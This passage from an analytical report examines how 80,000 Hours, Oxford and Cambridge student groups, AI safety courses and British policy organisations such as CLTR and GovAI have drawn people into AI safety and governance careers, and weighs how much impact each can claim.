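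80,000 Hours then reviewed its earlier claims and found that five changes it had scored at 100 or more did not meet its new standard. It concluded that it had been too ready to believe it had caused a lasting change of direction, especially in people who already had ties to effective altruism. Friends, local groups and other organisations in the movement also help people change careers, but someone who has dealt with all of them may name only 80,000 Hours when it asks.

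It had also made mistakes in valuing what it calls speed-ups, where advice brings forward a change that would have happened anyway. If a call leads someone to join an AI safety team two years early, the benefit is two extra years of safety work, less whatever the person would have learned elsewhere in that time and brought to the job later. 80,000 Hours had not properly subtracted this lost experience. Other errors made the results look worse. In 2018 staff gradually became stricter about what deserved a 10, and the organisation thought this had lowered its count of such changes by about 20%.

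In 2019, 80,000 Hours spent about one full-time employee's time on two replacements. One was a quicker system with explicit criteria, which it had not finished introducing by its review that year. The other was a close study of the few changes that accounted for most of the estimated value. When someone said 80,000 Hours had changed their direction, staff would now ask what else had influenced them. The organisation admitted that rating the top cases still required many judgement calls and that it was probably missing a substantial part of its impact.

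80,000 Hours also collected cases unevenly, because newsletter subscribers were much more likely to fill in its impact survey. It removed the newsletter appeal from its homepage in April 2019, and new subscriptions fell by about 40% for eight months. It later said this might have made its evaluation less reliable. The counts of plan changes therefore contain errors in both directions, and doubling or halving the counts would not correct all of these errors.

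*Our mistakes* also covers bad advice, some of it about AI. 80,000 Hours encouraged people in 2017 to become AI safety researchers before it had a good idea of how strong they needed to be in computer science. Early the next year, leading people in the field told it that researchers should be able to get into one of the top three or so doctoral programmes in machine learning. It settled on the top ten, but remained unsure. Some of the people it had advised were already following the older recommendation. Their training was not wasted, because they could still move into AI policy or engineering.

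From about 2017 to 2019, 80,000 Hours also led its keenest readers to think it favoured AI more than it did. When a staff member polled some of them in early 2020, they overestimated how highly staff valued AI careers, relative to other work on the long-term future, by a factor of two to five. Some readers may therefore have moved into AI because of a view that 80,000 Hours did not hold.

Few organisations publish as many of their own failures as 80,000 Hours, but a funder's analyst, rather than 80,000 Hours itself, found the largest of these errors. The 2025 review is less self-critical, and 80,000 Hours warned readers that its short format made it "more positively framed than it otherwise would be".

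### Neel Nanda's career

80,000 Hours publishes accounts of people who changed their career plans, including Neel Nanda, who studied mathematics at Cambridge. Near the end of his degree, he was choosing between a master's degree and a job in quantitative finance, where he had enjoyed several internships. He had been reading about the dangers of AI for years but was unsure how to work on them, or whether he wanted to.

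He then spoke to an adviser, who put him in touch with AI safety researchers. According to 80,000 Hours, Nanda says the call made him think more concretely about the subject and see it as a real option. He gave up both his earlier plans and spent a year on internships at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, at DeepMind and at a research centre in Berkeley. 80,000 Hours helped him find the Oxford internship. He then worked at Anthropic under Chris Olah on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. After a few months he left to do independent research, and in 2022 he joined DeepMind's interpretability team.

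There is a strong case for giving 80,000 Hours some credit, because it made introductions, helped with a specific internship, and spoke to Nanda just as he was choosing between finance and further study. This is much firmer evidence than a reader saying an article was inspiring.

It is harder to say how much credit the call deserves. Nanda already cared about the problem, so the call may only have brought his move into AI safety forward by a year or two, which he might otherwise have spent in finance or on a master's degree. The internships mattered too, because they let him picture a career in research and convinced him that the risk was urgent. He remained sceptical of longtermism at first and came to see AI safety as a way to save people alive today. He also thinks that when he chose to join Anthropic, he underestimated how much a mentor like Olah would matter.

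Asking Nanda again could narrow the possibilities, as Cotra's interviews did for other people, but he can only guess what he would have done without the call. 80,000 Hours also wrote the account itself, in the third person, and chose which story to publish. A fairer test would compare applicants who narrowly qualified for a call with those who narrowly missed one, and count how many in each group were working on AI safety a few years later. 80,000 Hours turns away enough people to make this comparison possible.

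### The dispute over jobs at AI companies

Nanda has also worked at Anthropic and DeepMind, two of the companies building the most advanced AI. Critics accuse 80,000 Hours of sending people to such companies to do capability work, which makes AI more powerful, although the organisation meant to make AI safer.

80,000 Hours has become more cautious in its advice about working at leading AI companies. In June 2023, its article *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* said that many roles at these companies had a high potential to reduce risks. To prepare this advice, 80,000 Hours had asked experts whether people worried about AI should take jobs that advance capabilities, and it published 11 of their replies in *Anonymous advice*. In August 2024, it substantially revised the article and retitled it *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). The new version says only that "some roles"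 have this potential and sums up its recommendation as "it's complicated". When 80,000 Hours posted the new version on the EA Forum, it said that events of the past year had made it more concerned about working for these companies.

In its revised article, 80,000 Hours says that the overwhelming majority of jobs at frontier companies probably speed up the development of dangerous AI. This includes jobs in marketing and product development, because they help the company succeed. 80,000 Hours makes an exception for roles aimed directly at safety, security or policy, and thinks some of these are among the most valuable jobs anywhere. People in these roles can work with stronger models and more computing power than outsiders. But 80,000 Hours warns that high pay can make it hard to leave, and that governments and independent testers may distrust applicants who still own shares in an AI company.

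80,000 Hours also rejects the defence that taking a harmful job makes no difference because someone else would do the work anyway. A company usually offers a job to the person it thinks will do it best, and these companies are short of talented people, so each recruit probably adds to the work they get done. This is a striking position for an organisation that became known for telling graduates that someone else would do the charity job. If 80,000 Hours is right, its placements matter more than they would if recruits were easily replaced, whether the work is helpful or harmful.

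In a July 2024 Forum post, *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raemon (2024) argued that OpenAI had shown itself too reckless and manipulative to deserve the free recruitment. OpenAI had used financial pressure to make departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it, and several safety researchers had left after losing confidence in the company. Raemon accepted that a few people with a clear plan and a strong will might still do good there, but objected to sending people from a public job board, since many of them would know little about the company.

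One commenter, Elizabeth, doubted that anyone qualified for a safety job at OpenAI would need 80,000 Hours to tell them about it. If she is right, listing the job does little for recruitment but lends OpenAI some of 80,000 Hours' reputation. Another commenter said they had complained twice about unsuitable listings at AI companies, and staff had removed one each time. This suggests that some jobs on the board did not meet 80,000 Hours' own standard. The organisation narrowed its OpenAI listings after the 2024 departures and later rewrote the warning beside them, but it did not remove the company from the board.

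The argument resumed in July 2025 under *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, the announcement of its new YouTube channel. An academic who had co-written a report on trustworthy AI with OpenAI staff followed the links from the first video to the job board, where three of the top five jobs were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The academic said a lot of safety work at such companies had helped them ship products, and policy staff had made the companies seem more trustworthy than they were. The academic also said the flow of people into companies had weakened AI safety research at universities, which might otherwise have produced independent critics and government advisers.

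Conor Barnes, who works on the job board, told a different critic in the same discussion that 80,000 Hours' policy was not to post capability jobs at frontier companies, and asked for examples of any it had posted by mistake. He said it would not list a job it considered harmful in the hope that one of its readers would do less damage than someone else, or a job in which a person could do good only by doing it badly.

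This policy, if staff apply it well, answers the charge that 80,000 Hours advertises capability work. But 80,000 Hours acknowledges that safety research can increase capabilities too. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method makes models easier to control, but it also makes them more useful, which has arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that much of this kind of research still reduces risk overall. A count of placements by employer can't test that guess, because it doesn't show what people worked on once hired.

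The academic's claim about universities is even harder to test. Nanda's move from an internship at an Oxford institute to jobs at two AI companies fits the claim. But the companies' high salaries and access to the most advanced models would have drawn researchers away from universities even if 80,000 Hours had never recommended working there.

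## Student groups at Oxford and Cambridge

People usually come to 80,000 Hours because they are already rethinking their careers. Student groups can reach people earlier, sometimes in their first week at university. The effective altruism groups at Oxford and Cambridge recruited students who had never heard of the movement and helped those already worried about AI to find reading, colleagues and paid work. Recruitment can add people to the field. Helping students who are already interested may only bring them in sooner, though it can also stop them from giving up.

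The Oxford and Cambridge groups are older than most. Oxford was the movement's home, and Cambridge had an early chapter of Giving What We Can, while some other leading universities had no group until 2016 or later. In Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey of people interested in longtermist work, the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received about half of the credit that respondents gave to groups of any kind. However, some respondents had run the groups they credited.

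### From the freshers' fair to the retreat

Many students first met the group at the freshers' fair, the autumn event where societies sign up new members. The Cambridge group had a table there, where it gave away large numbers of books by long-standing members of the movement. Interested students could then apply for an introductory reading course, which both groups call a fellowship. Around 2021 these courses usually lasted eight to ten weeks.

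The Oxford group calls its course the Arete Fellowship. Oxford Mathematical Institute's *Effective Altruism Oxford's Arete Fellowship* (2026) describes a recent six-week version. Each week, students spend up to two hours on reading and exercises, then discuss them in a small group for 90 minutes. The course starts with how to compare charities, then covers animals, future generations, AI safety, existential risk and careers. Students need no prior knowledge, but the organisers are especially keen on mathematicians because they consider rigorous thinking invaluable for problems such as AI risk. According to EA Cambridge, the Cambridge group has run a similar six-week course in groups of three to seven, with personal mentoring.

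Students who take an introductory course can go on to become organisers. James Lester joined the Cambridge course as a fresher and had become the group's president by his third year, when he was studying economics and considering a research career focused on humanity's long-term future, according to EA Cambridge's *Our Committee*.

Organisers also met students one to one. At one university, students could book a walk with a committee member, who would explain effective altruism and give career advice. Keen students might then go on a retreat or to a conference. On a retreat, they had a few days away from coursework to think about big questions and meet people who had already changed careers. Such meetings matter because an unfamiliar job is hard to picture, as Neel Nanda found before his internships.

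The later, more specialised steps were an AI reading group, a summer of research, and then a first grant or job. A student who arrived at university already interested in AI could skip the general course and go straight to these steps.

### Who paid the organisers, and whom they looked for

Running a large group takes more time than most students have, so the Centre for Effective Altruism paid some organisers. In 2020 it spent $1.32 million on grants that funded the equivalent of 20 full-time posts across 20 groups (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2020). It also ran a hiring round for Cambridge, and thought it probably would not have made a grant there without helping to find an organiser.

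The Centre judged that ten of its grants in 2019 had produced 64 weak cases of impact, 19 moderate ones and three strong ones. The programme's value therefore depends heavily on a few people, as with 80,000 Hours' plan changes. Open Philanthropy later became the main funder of organisers' time through its own fellowship.

At one stage the Centre gave extra calls and other support to 19 groups, including those at Oxford and Cambridge. It chose them mainly because their universities had a record of producing influential graduates, such as Nobel prize winners, politicians and major philanthropists.

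Organisers learned to give most of their time to students who might become "highly engaged", meaning likely to build their lives and careers around the movement's ideas. The reasoning resembles the argument for ranking careers. If one student goes on to spend forty years on AI safety, the hours an organiser spent with that student may achieve more than a term of talks to people who soon forget them. But organisers have to guess who that student will be, and they can see enthusiasm much more easily than ability or judgement.

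### What Oxford's institutes added

Oxford students were near people who worked in effective altruism professionally. In February 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $776,271 to the university for a new office for effective altruism organisations, according to Longterm Wiki's *University of Oxford — New Office for Effective Altruism Organizations*. The Centre for Effective Altruism and the student group ran a more advanced "in-depth" course together in early 2021, according to the Centre's *CEA update Q2 2021* (2021).

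Lewis Hammond and Ondrej Bajgar, who worked on AI at the Future of Humanity Institute, ran introductory AI safety workshops that linked the institute with the student group. Anne le Roux, who also worked on AI there, ran a course on AI governance, which covers the laws and institutions that shape how people develop AI. Oxford students could therefore go from discussing charities to taking an AI course run by someone at a research institute.

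Cambridge students had the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), but their organisers built more of the later steps into AI safety careers themselves. Oxford's institutes also served students from elsewhere. Nanda, for example, came from Cambridge to the Future of Humanity Institute. Nobody appears to have published how many members of the Oxford student group went on to work there, so the benefit of living nearby is plausible but unmeasured.

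### How the Cambridge AI safety course began

Before 2020, Cambridge had a casual reading group on technical AI safety that met to discuss a paper or blog post. Many newcomers could not follow the discussion and did not come back. Experienced members kept explaining the same basic ideas, so the group did not suit them either.

Beginners had few alternatives. The usual advice was to read everything on a specialist forum or talk to researchers. The forum posts came in no useful order, and newcomers could not tell the important ones from half-finished ideas. Researchers had little time for basic questions, and shy students were less likely to ask them.

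In November 2020, Dewi Erwan of the Cambridge effective altruism group discussed the problem with Richard Ngo, a doctoral student there who worked on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Ngo offered to write a curriculum. The first week covered what artificial general intelligence is and how people might build it. *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, which another group adapted from the Cambridge syllabus, assigns part of Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* for that week. It also assigns *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argues that general methods using more computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise. A student who accepts Sutton's argument has a reason to expect capable systems whose reasoning their designers do not understand.

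The first round ran from January to March 2021. Ten leaders of AI safety groups from around the world took the course in two groups of five, one led by Ngo and the other by Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher. Erwan and Ngo wanted the ten to lead discussions in later rounds.

For the second round they opened applications online. Erwan expected about 50, but the organisers received between 230 and 268 (their counts differ). He thought the pandemic lockdowns might partly explain the demand. The organisers accepted 168 people and found 28 facilitators. They grouped participants by knowledge of AI safety, experience in machine learning and career stage, which dealt with the main fault of the old reading group.

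The groups met for seven weeks in July and August 2021. Each week participants read for about two hours and talked for an hour and a half. They could then spend about ten hours on their own project. For the final three weeks, people interested in policy followed a different track, which grew into a separate course with eight weeks of readings and a four-week project, according to *AI Governance Course*.

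Some people already in AI safety had taught themselves from the original papers and thought serious newcomers could do the same without the course. The organisers answered that even very able people waste time assembling their own curriculum, and some would never find the best material. Other critics feared the course would draw attention to artificial general intelligence and inspire people to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. The organisers looked for applicants with a real interest in safety but could not control what participants did afterwards. Once ChatGPT made the subject famous in late 2022, the extra attention from a reading course mattered much less.

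The course soon spread beyond Cambridge, and most participants in 2021 lived outside Britain. Their median age was 24. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) later recommended both curricula to other student groups. Erwan and the reading group's former organiser went on to found BlueDot Impact, which took over the courses.

### The summer fellowships

The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative, a network of students and academics founded by Nandini Shiralkar, ran a ten-week research fellowship in Cambridge from July to September 2022. It invited all aspiring researchers, including undergraduates, to apply. Fellows received their expenses, a stipend and access to researchers, policymakers and grantmakers, according to the initiative's *CERI SRF '22*.

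AI safety was one of several streams. *Miscellaneous & Meta X-Risk Overview* (Aldred, 2022) lists biosecurity, nuclear risk and extreme climate change among the others. Two fellows, Hanna Pálya and Oscar Delaney, studied how to screen orders for synthetic DNA to stop anyone from using them to recreate a dangerous virus such as smallpox. Researchers at CSER mentored them, according to its *CERI Fellows 2022* (2022).

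The fellowship was close to the effective altruism group but not part of it, and the two shared an organiser, Olivia Benoit. According to the reference article *Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative*, Open Philanthropy had given the initiative nearly $750,000 for the fellowship by July 2022. Mentors earned £40 an hour. The funding let students try research for a summer without giving up a paid job, and the research gave them something to show a future employer.

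Shiralkar wrote that the application form helped applicants organise their thoughts about existential risk, and that several said they had learned something from filling it in. The organisers were mainly helping people who already wanted to work on these risks, but a long form could also draw in someone who was only curious.

Fellows presented their work at a symposium on 5 September 2022. The organisers were reviewing the fellowship's impact at the time, before deciding whether to run it again, according to Aldred (2022) in *CERI Research Symposium Presentations (incl. Youtube links)*. Shiralkar's organisation later changed its name to Existential Risk Alliance (ERA).

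### Following students through the numbers

Published figures cover some of these steps, but they come from different places and years.

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Freshers' fair | 2,000–3,000 people at one Cambridge fair |
| Introductory course | No separate figure; 1,082 people took introductory or more advanced courses in early 2021, across all groups |
| Completing an introductory course | About 81%, across all groups |
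| One-to-one conversation | No figure |
| Retreat or conference | No figure |
| Cambridge AI safety course, summer 2021 | 230–268 applied, 168 accepted, about 120 attended at least three-quarters of sessions |
| Cambridge summer fellowship | No figure for fellows or their later careers |
| Working on AI safety | 5% before the 2022 course, 37% after |

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA update, Q1 2021* (2021) reports that the combined number of people on introductory and more advanced courses rose from 310 in the last quarter of 2020 to 1,082 in the first quarter of 2021, although incomplete records for 2020 may account for some of the increase. The Centre counted people as completing an introductory course if they attended at least six of the eight sessions.

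The average completion rate for introductory courses across all groups is 81%. Nobody appears to have recorded how many of the students who finished the course at Oxford or Cambridge joined an AI reading group, so the completion rate can't be used to estimate how many moved from a general interest in doing good to work on AI.

*2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024), the organisers' report on the Cambridge AI safety course, states that the share of participants working on AI safety rose from 5% to 37%. The same rise among the 168 people accepted in 2021 would mean about 54 more people in the field. But some of them would have made the move anyway, because the course attracted people who were already interested and there were more jobs in AI safety by then.

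A survey of the 2021 participants after the course suggests a smaller effect. On average, they said they were 10% more likely to pursue a career in AI safety than before. If this means ten percentage points, and if it held for everyone accepted, the course added about 17 people worldwide. If a third of the participants lived in Britain, the higher estimate would come to about 18 people there and the lower to about 6. Even the lower estimate may be too high, because only 83 people filled in the survey, and those who had enjoyed the course were probably more likely to do so.

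Most participants had read a book or several blog posts about AI safety before they applied to the course. One said that without it they would have spent another year or two reading papers now and then, with less idea of which ones mattered. Another had already planned to leave a job to work on AI safety, and found that the course helped them prepare by setting aside a regular time each week.

One exception was a participant who said they would probably not have taken AI safety seriously without the course. Another had considered the field on and off for five years and decided that it did not suit them. That decision would count as a failure if the course were judged by how many participants took up AI safety careers, but it may have spared the person years of unsuitable work.

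The Cambridge AI course therefore mostly helped people who were already interested. The freshers' fair and the introductory courses recruited more people, but the figures for them stop too early to show whether anyone went into AI safety.

### The dispute over pressure on students

Theo Hawking made the most detailed criticism in *Bad omens in current community building* (2022), arguing that student groups drove away some of the people the movement most needed because organisers tried to produce as many highly engaged members as possible. Some organisers read introductory talks from prepared scripts and recorded private conversations in a database without asking. One admitted that if they knew a series of moves that would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" use it.

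Hawking imagined two students at a first meeting. One has heard many persuasive strangers and knows that an undergraduate can rarely refute an argument on the spot. She questions the assumptions, and the organisers thank her for the point and carry on as if the matter were settled. The other student has no idea what to do with his life and is delighted to find important work and a group of friends. The organisers count him as a success and never learn why she left. If this happens every year, the group gradually loses the people best able to notice its mistakes.

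This would matter even to someone who only wanted more AI safety researchers. Hawking accepted that one person working on AI safety is worth more than a hundred machine learning researchers who think it matters but change nothing. But he believed that the few best researchers account for most of the field's progress and reason unusually well, so a method that puts off sceptics could attract more researchers and still do harm. He offered this only as a possibility. His examples came from his own and his friends' experiences, and he did not name his university.

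A Cambridge organiser who had been active since 2015 described local reactions to effective altruism in a comment on *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*. At a recent freshers' fair, people at another society's table, just beyond the effective altruism one, overheard about ten groups of three calling the movement a cult. That is about 30 people out of 2,000 to 3,000, or 1% to 1.5%. The true share was probably higher, because most people who thought so would not have said it within earshot. Two outsiders told the organiser that the free books felt like doctrine and that membership seemed to be all or nothing.

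Another commenter saw no reason to change useful methods because of a few sarcastic teenagers. The organiser answered that many of the critics had probably encountered the movement before, and that they were students at one of the country's best universities for science, the people the group hoped to attract. This is a fair answer, since a group that wants such students for their judgement should not dismiss their criticism.

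An Oxford student described similar pressure at a younger age in Cherwell's *The ‘cult’ that recruited Oxbridge students… including me*. In 2022 the writer attended Leaf, a ten-day summer school for sixth-formers at an Oxford college. Leaf spent over £2,000 on each participant. It was separate from the student groups but used many of the same ideas. Discussions tended towards ranking extinction risks above poverty and climate change, and 17-year-olds weighed up such problems in hour-long sessions. The writer doubted that everyone was convinced, but credited Leaf with a lasting wish to do useful work. Its director, Jamie Harris, pointed to alumni who raised money for anti-poverty charities.

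How much a beginner can judge is harder to determine than whether organisers were pushy. After seven weeks of specialist reading, participants in the Cambridge AI course often said they were still confused about inner and outer alignment. Outer alignment concerns whether the goal developers train a system towards matches what people want, and inner alignment concerns whether the system learns that goal. One participant thought some of the governance material repeated intuitions and open questions without teaching much. Among those who answered the survey, 42% had become more concerned about AI and 5% had become less concerned. Either good arguments or a one-sided reading list could have produced that result.

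Students on a general introductory course spend far less time on AI, so they are less able to judge whether it should shape their careers. Some organisers replied that leaving AI out would be less honest, because it was central to the movement and newcomers deserved to know that early. Organisers at one university kept the week on AI but made the readings on AI careers optional. This is a sensible compromise, since students can learn why some people fear advanced AI without having to consider a career in it straight away.

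The Centre for Effective Altruism also tried to improve how it chose organisers. By 2023 it was putting counterarguments to applicants in interviews. It most often rejected people because they agreed with the movement's ideas without understanding the arguments, and it told them to read more and apply again. It still accepted some who misunderstood important points, because it expected students to learn. It also stopped offering stipends to organisers who didn't ask for them. On retreats, its staff defended the movement's basic idea but encouraged students to keep friends and communities outside the movement who could challenge what they heard.

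The Cambridge organiser, by contrast, had come to prefer groups built around a single problem, where students could work on AI safety without identifying as effective altruists. Such groups have a clear purpose from the start and put less pressure on students to accept a whole set of beliefs. They do not help students judge whether to make a career of AI safety, because someone who joins an AI safety group has usually decided that already.

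Some students had once practised making that comparison in the Oxford Prioritisation Project, where they used the movement's methods to reach their own conclusions about what to support. The current Cambridge course partly returns to this approach. From the fifth week, students start a research project with a mentor, and they can later enter it for a £2,000 prize, according to Cambridge SU, the students' union. A project gives a sceptical student more room to disagree than a weekly discussion does. But the Cherwell writer suspected that some fellow participants at Leaf had cared more about essay prizes and free trips than about doing good, and a £2,000 prize could attract similar applicants.

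## British policy organisations as first jobs

Students can learn from a reading course why advanced AI might be dangerous, but people mostly learn how a government department decides what to do about it at work. Three British organisations offered this experience outside the civil service. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a think tank in Whitehall. The All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations brings together MPs and peers and has a very small paid staff. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began in Oxford and runs research fellowships.

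These organisations may have turned interested graduates into policy specialists, or they may have given salaries and better access to people who already had the expertise and would have worked on these risks anyway. A list of staff is not enough to tell which happened, but what people did before they joined is a useful guide.

### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience

Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther founded CLTR under the name Alpenglow. By June 2020 it was helping other groups to approach the government, and by 2021 it had taken its present name. CLTR says its founders were responding to modern government's permanent tendency to put urgent matters ahead of important ones. It works on extreme risks, meaning global threats that could devastate lives and economies, such as an engineered pandemic or a major accident caused by AI in critical infrastructure. Nuclear war and extreme climate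 change also fit this definition, but CLTR does not currently focus on them.

Both founders had already worked in government. Mercer trained as a lawyer and helped to run a London public affairs consultancy. He then became head of external affairs at the Department for International Development, according to CSER's profile *Angus Mercer*. Dannreuther had worked in seven government departments, most recently as a strategy consultant at the Cabinet Office, according to CSER's *Sophie Dannreuther*. They knew how officials worked and set out to connect them with academics who studied long-term dangers.

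In 2021 the two founders and nine other people published *Future Proof*, a report on how Britain should prepare for extreme risks. Their co-authors included Toby Ord, who launched Giving What We Can; Sam Hilton, who ran the parliamentary group; Markus Anderljung, who now works at GovAI; and Jade Leung, who has since become chief technology officer of AISI and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. The list suggests that British work on these risks involved a small circle of people who wrote together before some of them took up government posts. It does not show who recruited whom, or that everyone who worked on the report was an effective altruist.

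In December, CLTR (2021) announced its first two employees. One of them, Jess Whittlestone, had co-written the report before her appointment as head of AI policy. She had a degree in mathematics and philosophy from Oxford and a doctorate in behavioural science from Warwick. She had previously worked in Cambridge's research centres, as a senior research fellow and deputy director of a programme on the future of AI, and had advised several government bodies, including the Office for AI.

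The other recruit, Gabriella Overödder, had worked as a sustainability consultant before she ran Effective Altruism Sweden as its executive director. She had also done contract work for 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism. CLTR made her operations manager and strategy adviser. Her career is a clear case of a move from the movement's organisations into a British policy group, although her main task was to run the group while it grew.

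CLTR planned to grow from its two founders to six people by the summer of 2022. The first two of the four new places went to people with several years' experience, and a new graduate would have struggled to compete for the other two.

Those who did get in learned how to put research into a form that officials could use. Whittlestone's job was to develop recommendations on AI and press for them in senior policy circles. CLTR says its AI and biosecurity units contributed to six commentaries on the Cabinet Office's draft assessments of chronic risks, the dangers that build up slowly. Such work depends on officials being willing to show drafts to outsiders. CLTR also briefed Labour representatives on the "three lines" model of risk management. In large companies that use it, the people who run an activity manage its risks, a separate team sets standards and checks on them, and independent auditors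 check both.

Money for more posts came mainly from a funder with a declared interest in AI. Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience General Support* records a grant of £4 million over three years and an offer to match up to £3 million from other donors. If CLTR raised the full £3 million elsewhere, it would have £10 million, £7 million of it from Open Philanthropy. The first £4 million is about £1.3 million a year, which would support about 16 people if each employee costs £80,000, including an office and overheads. That is well over twice the team planned for 2022.

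### The parliamentary group

An all-party parliamentary group is a group of MPs and peers who meet to discuss a subject. Parliament recognises these groups but gives them no powers or money, so an active one needs somebody else to pay for its secretariat.

Cambridge students created the APPG for Future Generations in October 2017, with support from CSER, after a research project on how other countries' political systems represent people not yet born. The group launched in Parliament the following January, chaired by Daniel Zeichner MP, with 17 other MPs and peers as members, according to CSER (2018). The Intergenerational Foundation named Tildy Stokes and Natalie Jones as the leaders of the Cambridge students and graduates behind it. For about 18 months, students and volunteers organised events for parliamentarians without needing to be hired first.

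In late 2018 the outgoing organisers chose Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon to take over, and they started the following March with about £30,000. According to their biographies in APPG for Future Generations' *About the Secretariat*, Hilton had spent five years as a civil servant, had led the team responsible for civil nuclear safety policy, and had founded and run Effective Altruism London. Baylon had led work on cyber security at Chatham House, the foreign affairs institute, and headed a research unit at the insurer AXA. Hilton describes his own background as a mixture of effective altruism and the civil service, and hers as defence, foresight and think tanks.

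The post closest to a graduate's first job was at the APPG for Future Generations, which hired Natasha Brian as a junior member of staff in spring 2020 on £32,000 a year. *APPG for Future Generations impact report 2020-2021* (Brian and Hilton, 2021) puts the cost of the whole secretariat at £63,500 over 13 months, which paid for the equivalent of 1.7 full-time posts. Staff spent 35% of their time on campaigns, 25% on research, 20% on events and recruiting members, and the rest on administration and networking. Someone in this job would learn to find speakers, draft articles for politicians to sign and keep members of rival parties working together.

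They could also learn how slowly a policy moves. In 2020 the staff helped Philippa Whitford, a Scottish National Party MP, draft a resolution on the wellbeing of current and future generations, which the party's conference passed that November. The party then put the resolution's content into a manifesto under a different title, and after the Greens joined the Scottish Government, Patrick Harvie became responsible for appointing a future generations commissioner. The secretariat counted this as one of its two significant results for the year. At the end of 2025, Sam Hilton wrote in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review* that a new commissioner was still possible but "somewhat unlikely".

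The group gave people experience, but with fewer than two full-time posts, it had no senior job for a junior to move into. Hilton tried and failed to raise money to expand. In February 2021 he received another job offer and cut his work for the group to one day a week. Brian resigned in March 2022, and Baylon later took over full time. When she had to stop work for family reasons in early 2024, there was no money for a replacement, and the group lost its registration that March. It registered again and resumed events in November 2025.

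When Hilton did most of the work, the group concentrated on risk management, pandemics and long-term decisions in government. Under Baylon it moved towards defence, scenario planning and Ukraine. Hilton accepts that funders aligned with effective altruism may for a time have paid for work that did not closely match their interests, and he thinks he should have warned them more clearly. The group trained people for British policy work in general. None of its main projects was about AI, so anyone who went on to AI policy would have had to learn about AI elsewhere.

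### GovAI's fellowships

GovAI takes in many more newcomers. It started about ten years ago on the premise, then speculative, that AI progress would probably transform the world within decades. In April 2025 it moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in London, partly to be closer to the people it advises. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes three programmes for people entering or changing direction within the field.

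| GovAI programme | Length | People in 2025 | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal Fellowship | Three months, full time | 81 | A supervised research project, with seminars and talks from practitioners |
| Research Scholar | One year | 15 | Their own research, with the option of a secondment |
| Policy Program | Twelve weeks, part time and remote | 16 | Guided study and practical exercises on AI policy |

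The report's training section gives 81 fellows, while the director's introduction gives 74. The fellowship more than doubled in a year if the higher figure is right. GovAI ran two groups in London and, for the first time, one in Washington. It received 18,000 applications, or about 220 for each place. Fellows are on the payroll, so a graduate doesn't need savings to take part.

Fellows choose their own research question and work on it under a supervisor. They also meet practitioners who may later hire them or advise them on where to apply. The longer Research Scholar post allows more ambitious work. Amelia Michael became a scholar in 2025 and that December published a study comparing the cost of building and running data centres in the United Arab Emirates and the United States. She estimated costs for a hypothetical 100-megawatt site in each country and found the totals similar, which suggested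 that American companies had other reasons for going to the Gulf. She had to turn a policy question into a calculation and say where the data were too sparse to support it, as a civil servant advising ministers on AI must also be able to do.

About 60% of GovAI's former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish. Most of the others are in graduate education, temporary jobs or other fields, including technical AI safety. Fellows from 2025 have gone to AISI, think tanks and companies such as Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Former scholars moved to AISI, Microsoft and CLTR in 2025. A graduate could therefore start with a three-month fellowship, spend a year as a scholar and then join CLTR. GovAI reports these moves by group, so it is unclear how many people have taken all three steps.

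If the three groups of fellows in 2025 were the same size, London would have had 54 fellows. If 60% of them stayed in the field, about 32 would have longer-term jobs in it a year later, though some of those jobs would be abroad. Even so, a single programme may now send more people into AI governance each year than CLTR and the parliamentary group together employed in their early years.

GovAI has far more money for this than the parliamentary group ever had. It spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024. About 60% went on staff, including fellows. Its funders included Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and individuals who donated through Giving What We Can's platform.

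### Whether the jobs made specialists

A person can care about a problem for years without knowing how to work on it, as Neel Nanda did before his internships. Training turns someone like that, who is already committed, into a specialist. The fairest test of these organisations is therefore how much their staff learned there, whatever first interested them in the work.

On this test, CLTR added little to Whittlestone's expertise, since she was already publishing on AI policy and advising officials, but it gave her a post in which she could spend all her time on British policy. This was useful because universities reward papers, and academics who advise officials usually have to fit that work around their research. Mercer, Dannreuther and Hilton had learned about government by working in it, and they took that knowledge to new organisations. Critics of these groups usually describe people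 moving in the opposite direction.

Brian's job is better evidence that such jobs train people. She joined in a junior post and within about 18 months was the first-named author of the group's impact report. The secretariat also changed its plans to suit her strengths. But one person's progress at such a small organisation cannot show how well these jobs usually prepare people, and the training was not in AI.

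GovAI probably trained the most people, though some of its scholars were not newcomers. John Halstead, a former scholar, now leads its threat modelling team, which works out in detail how someone might use AI to cause harm. GovAI says he has extensive experience of threat modelling and of running research teams. His year as a scholar may have taught him a good deal about AI, but he probably started it with more experience than most beginners.

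The 60% figure may also overstate the fellowship's effect, because GovAI, like 80,000 Hours with its advising calls, can pick people who would have done well anyway. Many applicants had presumably decided on AI governance before they applied, since few people would spend three months researching a subject they did not care about. GovAI has built its first comprehensive database of former participants' careers, which it plans to use to improve selection and support. It could also track the applicants who narrowly missed a place. If half of them reached similar jobs within a year, the fellowship would be responsible for about ten percentage points of the 60%, though it might also have improved participants' skills or sped up their careers.

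My reading of these records would be too generous if it counted every former fellow as someone GovAI had created.

Counting none would be too harsh, because hardly any university courses cover the same ground and beginners have few other places to practise under supervision.

### Into government

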